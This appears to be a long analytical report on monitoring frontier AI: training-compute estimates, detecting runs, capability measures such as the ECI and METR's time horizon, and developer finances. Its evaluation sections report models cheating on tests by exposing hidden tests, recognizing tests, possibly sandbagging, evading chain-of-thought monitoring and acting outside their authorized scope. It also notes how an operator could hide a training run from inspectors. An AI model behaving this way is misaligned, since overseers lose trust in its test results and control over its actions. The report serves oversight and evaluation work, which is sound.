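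The estimates of Grok 4's training FLOP and chip-hours are hard to reconcile. At the 16-bit peak, 246 million H100-hours could produce at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilization of 57%. That would be high for pre-training alone, and even more unusual for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently. At 35% utilization, the same hours would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates is off. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. A range of 3 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP seems safer than the single figure.

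GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how far two methods can disagree. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives it 6.4 × 10²⁵, based on benchmark scores. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimated the hardware, at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilization the low ends of both ranges give:

40,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

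The high ends give 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lowest hardware estimate is well above the benchmark estimate, unless utilization was only about 20%. The hardware estimate is more trustworthy here because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. The middle of the hardware range is also 3.6 times the benchmark figure, a gap within the known error of the benchmark method.

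There is no figure for the training compute of GPT-5, released in August 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that its final run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. That would make GPT-5 the first numbered GPT model to use less compute than its immediate predecessor. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. New methods for training reasoning models then improved post-training so much that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

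OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic was beating it at coding and the methods need a lot of specially prepared data and many experiments, which are slow on large models. This explanation is plausible given OpenAI's incentives, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

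If Epoch AI is right, the best model may not come from the largest training run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold each year. GPT-5 apparently did not set a compute record, so a monitor looking only for record-breaking runs would have missed it.

Nobody seems to have published a compute estimate for a closed model released in 2026. As of July, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which was then a year old. Larger runs have probably taken place. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Five percent of the $50 billion, at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, would pay for a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least three times Grok 4's. But this shows only what OpenAI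 could afford. GPT-6 is now out, but Epoch AI's prediction that it would use more compute than GPT-4.5 remains untested.

### What counts as the run?

The formulas work best for a model that one cluster pre-trains from start to finish, with a little fine-tuning at the end. Current models fit that description less and less.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the good ones. The training tokens are the model's own output, and developers don't usually say how many there were. Generating a token takes only the first two of the six operations, and the developer may discard many answers without training on them, so the factor of 6 doesn't apply to every token.

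Utilization also drops during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, a sign of how little outsiders know about it. Suppose a developer spends three months on pre-training with 100,000 H100s, then three months on reinforcement learning with the same chips. At 35% and 10% utilization, pre-training uses 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reinforcement learning uses 0.8 × 10²⁶. If the developer says it used equal compute for both, it could mean chip-hours, and an outsider who takes it to mean FLOP and doubles the pre-training figure will overestimate the total by more than half.

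A developer can use a large model to generate synthetic training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one, and there is no agreed answer. If GPT-5 was trained on data generated by a larger model, counting that model's training compute could reverse the claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, has the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 took its reasoning skills from a model in the company's R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for V3's post-training do not appear to include R1's training. For V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Counting only the final model leaves out the compute used to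 train the specialists. The model being imitated can also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic had paid for the compute behind whatever MiniMax's models gained from those exchanges.

A run also no longer has to take place in one building or without interruption. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to spread across sites, because separate groups of chips can generate answers independently. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any task on its cluster to make room for a more urgent one. For V4's post-training, the company built a system that records every generated token, so an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped.

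Finally, most research compute goes to work that comes before the final run or never leads to a release. Press reports based on documents that OpenAI showed investors put its 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) $5 billion. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong:

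| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and without those models the share falls to 12.2%. The OpenAI documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

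Three companies are too few to show whether followers, who can copy what works, need fewer experiments than leaders. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. The final run is a small part of a developer's research spending, which is more useful for a monitor to know. Legal thresholds that count only that run leave out most of the spending.

### Signs of a run in progress

All of this describes finished runs. A monitor would also like to know that a large run has started, months before the model is released. Such runs use a small share of compute. In 2024, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending, so a busy chip picked at random was probably doing something else.

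A new site with a known user is the best clue that a training run is under way. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 relies on Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch sized partly from satellite images. Epoch thinks the run began there in May 2024 and ended in September. Someone who knew that spring that the cluster was ready and that OpenAI would use it could have made a good guess that a large training run would soon start, because a developer has little reason to wait once its largest cluster works. They would also have had about five months between the likely end of training and the release. But Epoch made its Goodyear estimate after the release. It is harder to guess which site has the main run when a developer is using several large ones at once, as OpenAI is now.

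Electricity use can confirm that a site is busy. Epoch AI's calculation for Grok 4 starts from 700 watts per H100, roughly doubles it for other computing equipment, adds 20% for cooling and power losses, and assumes that average draw is three-quarters of the peak. The result is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 128 MW for 100,000 chips. A utility's records could show a load like that starting in a particular week, but not its purpose, because chips that serve customers also draw a lot of power. Demand from users should rise and fall over the day while pre-training runs around the clock, but a developer can run experiments when user demand is low. The records may also be incomplete. Gas turbines on site appear to have supplied most of the power for Grok 4's training, so the local grid operator would have seen only part of the load.

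Developers' statements are sometimes much more specific. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, for safety reasons, until August 28, 2026. It had also paused other reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Satellite images could not have shown that the large run existed, what kind it was, that it was the largest of its kind OpenAI had planned, or when it could start. The disclosure does not give the run's size, site or expected duration.

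It also offers a test of the other signs. A monitor with hourly power data for OpenAI's main sites can look for a change around August 28. There may be none, because OpenAI had every reason to give the waiting chips other work. In that case, power data can show that a site is operating but probably couldn't confirm that a developer had kept a promise to pause a run.

Release dates provide weaker evidence. Denain and Wu match each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, and a monitor can use such a lag to guess when a new model was in training. A long gap between releases can be a sign of training problems. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* suggests that pressure on DeepSeek to use Chinese chips probably led to a failed training run and delayed V4 by months. DeepSeek's report describes serious instability during training, which fits that account but would also fit a run that had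 problems and recovered. A company may also delay a finished model to test it, or keep it for internal use, and outsiders can't tell either case from a training problem.

### Telling training from inference

With access to the data center, inspectors should in principle be able to distinguish pre-training from inference using meters on the power supply and taps on the network cables. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must regularly exchange their results, which creates heavy traffic across the whole cluster. In inference, small groups of chips can each serve a separate copy of the model, so little data needs to pass between groups.

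Baker and colleagues examine how such measurements could support an international agreement that covers thousands of chips over several months. They do not propose to classify a workload from its power curve alone. In their scheme the operator declares what it ran, and inspectors check the declaration:

| Measurement | What inspectors check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors in the data center, plus a small trusted cluster to rerun samples of the work |
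| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Devices on the cables that both sides have vetted; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Features in the chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Secure chips, which may mean replacing existing ones |

To use the power meters, researchers still need a reliable way to predict the highest utilization a given workload can reach on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

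The prediction matters because an operator could hide a second run by declaring a lower utilization than its chips achieved. Suppose it declares a 90-day run on 10,000 H100s at 25% utilization when 40% was achievable. If the chips ran at 40%, the undeclared 15 percentage points amount to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Inspectors who didn't know that 40% was possible would have no reason to object. An operator could also design code and data to pass when inspectors rerun samples, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as another open problem.

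Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of the work is generating answers, which uses the chips in almost the same way. A network tap might show when the developer updates the weights, but between updates the cluster could look like an ordinary chatbot service. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know whether the answers go to users or back into training.

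## How capable are the models, including those not yet released?

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a finished model can do, so a monitor also needs test results. Developers publish benchmark scores when they announce most new models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each one is informative only for a while, because every model fails most of the tasks at first and passes most of them later. Analysts therefore combine results from many tasks into one number. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

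### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI borrows a method that schools use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. In Epoch AI's formula, the score to expect is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as the model gets better.

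Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, using only a table of models' scores on 41 benchmarks. It links easier and harder benchmarks through models tested on both. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how the slope affects scores. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's own figures. The last row is calculated with the formula for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI put at 167 in September 2026.

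| Capability (ECI) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models that score near 145 on the index very well, but it barely separates models near 167. A model five index points above Astra would score less than one percentage point higher on ARC-AGI, compared with four or five on WeirdML. Because benchmarks saturate in this way, the index constantly needs harder ones.

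The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. Individual scores are less precise than the trend: the 90% interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress.

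*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, deliberately uses the simplest statistical model that could work, giving each AI model a single number. This limits the index's use for monitoring, because a specialized model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low ECI. Epoch AI's separate cyber index is a better guide for someone worried about hacking.

### METR's time horizon

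METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

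Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the slope, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7. It should succeed on 80% of 1-hour tasks, 67% of 2-hour tasks and 33% of 8-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 1 hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

This is the ECI's curve with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty from models' results alone, as the ECI does, and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. If that relation holds for harder tasks, analysts could estimate human times without paying people to spend a week on each task.

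Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's main results:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its tasks can't give reliable results above 16 hours, because fitting the curve requires tasks the model fails, and few of those are left. The interval for Opus 4.6 was already wide, from 5 to 66 hours.

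The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish a 2-hour task much faster than a person would. A 2-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every 2-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

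Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR concedes much of this. Its tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and it found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

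Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of an employee's work. It is a weaker objection to ranking models by horizon, as long as METR tested them on the same tasks.

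METR has also tried a measure with no upper limit, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two of the older models made no real progress, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

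### Same model, different score

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model packed code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
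|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, entirely because of a marking rule. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

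What a model can do also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the 99.9% score is more useful to a monitor assessing what Astra can do for skilled users.

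Errors in benchmark questions can hide progress at the top of the scale, because a model that solves a faulty problem correctly gets no credit. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and published a corrected version in June 2026. The corrected top tier has only 43 problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on this tier and GPT-5.5 about 75%, a difference of about six problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43, so the tier could no longer rank the best models.

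Rankings can also change with the version of the test. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a composite index whose scores mean little without the version number. On version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and came fourth, behind three Anthropic models, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the version current in September, it scored 53 and tied for first. Another edition of Astra's page gives 57.

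Contamination is harder to detect. Test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, and the model can then partly recall them. noze reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on an edition rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Contamination could explain the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder. If a model that finished training before either edition existed also did much worse on the new one, difficulty would be the better explanation.

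Safeguards can lower a score as well. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests that look dangerous, and an evaluator can either count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index this way, and Fable's score includes those answers.

### Models that recognize a test

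A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It might avoid misconduct, which makes it look safer than it is, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which makes it look less capable than it is. Researchers call the second behavior sandbagging.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the system card, OpenAI's description of the model's tests and safeguards. Scores on some of the card's biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on those tests, but chance could explain a small drop just as easily.

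Evaluators look for such behavior mainly in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR read Sol's chain of thought and found the model reasoning about the test environment. But OpenAI found that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor did.

METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outside tests can't rule that out, because checking it requires deep access to the developer's own systems.

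### What independent evaluators can see

Developers choose which results to announce and under what conditions. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model answered. If Fable scored around 60%, those nine tasks could have raised its score by up to 3 points or lowered it by up to 4, so Astra would still lead, but by an uncertain margin.

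Developers' reported scores are not always inflated. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's top tier, which matches Epoch AI's own figure of 97.6% after rounding. The large discrepancy on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness, which suggests that a monitor should compare test conditions before suspecting a developer of inflating its scores.

Outside evaluators differ mostly in their access:

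| Evaluator | What it tested | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly released models | About the same as a paying customer's |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | DeepSeek's models | Published weights |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-6 Astra before release | OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Two versions of the model, with raw chain of thought |
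| METR | The best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | The models, with raw chain of thought |

Epoch AI combines its own tests with results from independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable scores as well as favorable ones. It also uses developers' own figures, so its data still partly reflects which results developers chose to publish.

The American center could test DeepSeek's models without the company's permission, since anyone can run a model whose weights are public. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity.

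The British institute gets access that no customer has. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had run a pre-release version of Astra in simulated networks without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of the released version could not have measured this, because that version refuses advanced cyber requests. The institute and METR also tested Claude Fable 5.2 before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

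OpenAI gave METR deep access to Sol on the condition that OpenAI approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well. A monitor can use this lag to estimate when an ability will be beyond any developer's control.

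Xiaomi said in September 2026 that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of the other open models in its comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose system card OpenAI published on July 9, scored 47 on the same index, which puts MiMo about two and a half months behind it. Sol was probably not the first closed model at that level, because Claude Fable 5 came out a month earlier and scored slightly higher than Sol on an older version of the index. MiMo's lag behind closed models therefore seems to be at least three months.

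The true lag is probably longer than this estimate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The estimate also compares MiMo only with models that the public could use.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Developers use their best models internally before they release them, and some they never release. The delay is hard to measure because companies rarely announce when internal use begins. An outsider can take the earliest evidence that a model existed and count from there, which usually gives a minimum:

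| Model | Earliest evidence, 2026 | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested it in March | June 9, as Fable 5 | At least 10 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discussed its risks on August 7 | From September 3 | At least 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | Training ended in August or September | November, as Fable 5.2 | 5 to 15 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ended in July | None planned | – |
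| OpenAI's mathematics model | A result announced in September | Still unreleased in October | Unknown |

The first row compares a class of models rather than a single model, because Fable 5 was a later model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use.

At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, a release delay of 10 to 15 weeks corresponds to about 3 to 4 points. The best internal model would then be ahead of the best public model by most of a doubling in time horizon, and ahead of the best open-weight models by about half a year. These estimates assume that internal progress has been as fast as public progress, but it may have been faster at Anthropic.

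From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on AECI, the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably explains most of the acceleration.

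Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that, from the public models alone, an outsider could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models' scores make that reading much harder to defend. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in an earlier system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

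The result is still uncertain. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also can't recalculate it. According to an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the index relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with few links to public data, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

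Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of the argument, although METR did disclose which kinds of data it saw and that Anthropic had made cuts.

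Developers sometimes report on models that nobody outside the company can use. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that Model 2 was for internal use only and was 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz equates that lead with about a month of progress but suspects that the index understates the model's capability, because Anthropic built it for research and may have skipped some general skills. Even when a model is released, its internal version may be more capable. The version of Model 3 that METR saw was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to the later system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

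OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra calls it the company's first "externally released" model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. One candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved that model's planned public release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Someone following only the public releases would have seen that a version number was skipped, but not why.

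An unreleased model's output can also be evidence of its capability. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm those results without access to the model. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even a fully checked collection would show only what the model can do at its best. To estimate its reliability, an outsider would need to know how many problems it attempted, how many it failed, and how much computation and human help each success took.

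## What belongs in a developer's profile?

Test results describe one model at a time, so a monitor also needs a profile of the developer to judge what it could build next and who could order it to stop. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI companies* is a good starting point. It tracks revenue, funding, staff, compute spending and usage at developers near the frontier, using company disclosures, executives' statements and press reports. Epoch AI records dated figures for each company, with notes on the evidence and on its confidence in them. It has no formal criteria for including a company, so a little-known developer could easily be left out.

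A monitor concerned with risk would need several more fields:

| Field | What it helps to judge | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Who can order a release or a pause | Prospectus | Private companies rarely publish one |
| Revenue | How much growth the developer can pay for itself | Audited accounts | Months late; units of larger groups are hard to separate out |
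| Funding | How much more it can spend | Prospectus, funding announcements | Headline sums can include money not yet paid |
| Staff | Size and direction of its research | Company reports | A total doesn't show who does research |
| Computing supply | What it could train next | Supply contracts in filings | Usually in dollars, not chips |
| Models | What it can do now | Technical papers, independent tests | Little on unreleased models |
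| Security | How easily someone could steal its models | Incident reports | No reports may mean no detection |
| Research done by AI | Whether progress could speed up | The developer's own measurements | Hard to check from outside |
| Safety commitments | What should make it stop | Published safety framework | The developer can rewrite it |

### What Anthropic's prospectus added

An S-1, the prospectus for a US stock market listing, contains audited annual accounts, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI submitted a draft confidentially in June but has not made it public. Its president, Greg Brockman, believes the company could be ready to list in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

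The prospectus is most useful for showing who controls the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of it, but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake, elect four of the seven directors. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of stock, but their class of shares carries no vote. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A profile therefore needs to list voting rights and the power to elect directors as well as shareholdings.

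The accounts also need careful reading, because a net loss can include large charges that use no cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflected the rise in the notes' value as the company became more valuable. The operating loss, which leaves out that charge, was $693 million, and Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

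The amended filing of November 2 lists about $895 billion of Anthropic's future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $18 billion at an annual rate, so the coming year's commitments are almost four times as high. This fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold per year.

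Other sources give smaller totals. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists contracts with named suppliers that add up to $637 billion, and the Wall Street Journal counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements in a draft. A profile should record what each total covers, or readers could mistake the differences for changes over time.

### Run rates and booked revenue

Before a company publishes accounts, outsiders mostly see its annualized revenue, or run rate, which is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Reuters, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate*, 2026). Booked revenue is what the company earned over a stated period.

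A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its booked revenue. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, but its booked revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. A run rate also assumes that sales will continue at the current pace for a year. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and five of them provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

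The table compares 2026 run rates with booked revenue. The February and May figures come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the last column is revenue for the same quarter multiplied by four.

| Developer and date | Run rate | Who gave the figure | Quarter's revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $14bn | The company | $18.9bn |
| Anthropic, May | $47bn | The company | $46.2bn |
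| Anthropic, July | Over $65bn | Anonymous source | $67.8bn |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20bn | Chief financial officer | Not public |
| OpenAI, September | Near $70bn | Anonymous sources, September | Not public |
| OpenAI, September | Almost $50bn | Anonymous source and leaked documents, October | Not public |

Anthropic's figures largely agree with its accounts. The February figure looks low because revenue was rising so fast that March pulled up the quarter's average. The other two are within 5% of the accounts, even though one came from an anonymous source. Figures from a leaked draft of the prospectus were more accurate still. BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* used the draft to report 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, an operating loss above $8 billion and a net loss of almost $42 billion, and all three matched the later public filing.

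OpenAI's $70 billion revenue figure fell by $20 billion within two weeks, and accounts of the mistake differ. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number, which CNBC gave as $68 billion, included gross revenue from partnerships to make it comparable with Anthropic's, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. BusinessToday's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* instead reports that investors heard revenue had grown by 70% and applied that to an earlier figure of $40 billion, which also gives $68 billion. To add to the confusion, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

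OpenAI's and Anthropic's quarterly revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon and OpenAI doesn't. In the second quarter OpenAI reported $6.7 billion and Anthropic $11.6 billion. Reuters says sales through cloud companies made up half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If the share was still half, leaving those sales out would cut Anthropic's quarter to $5.8 billion, less than OpenAI's. Deducting only the 16% of those sales that Anthropic pays the cloud companies would leave $10.6 billion.

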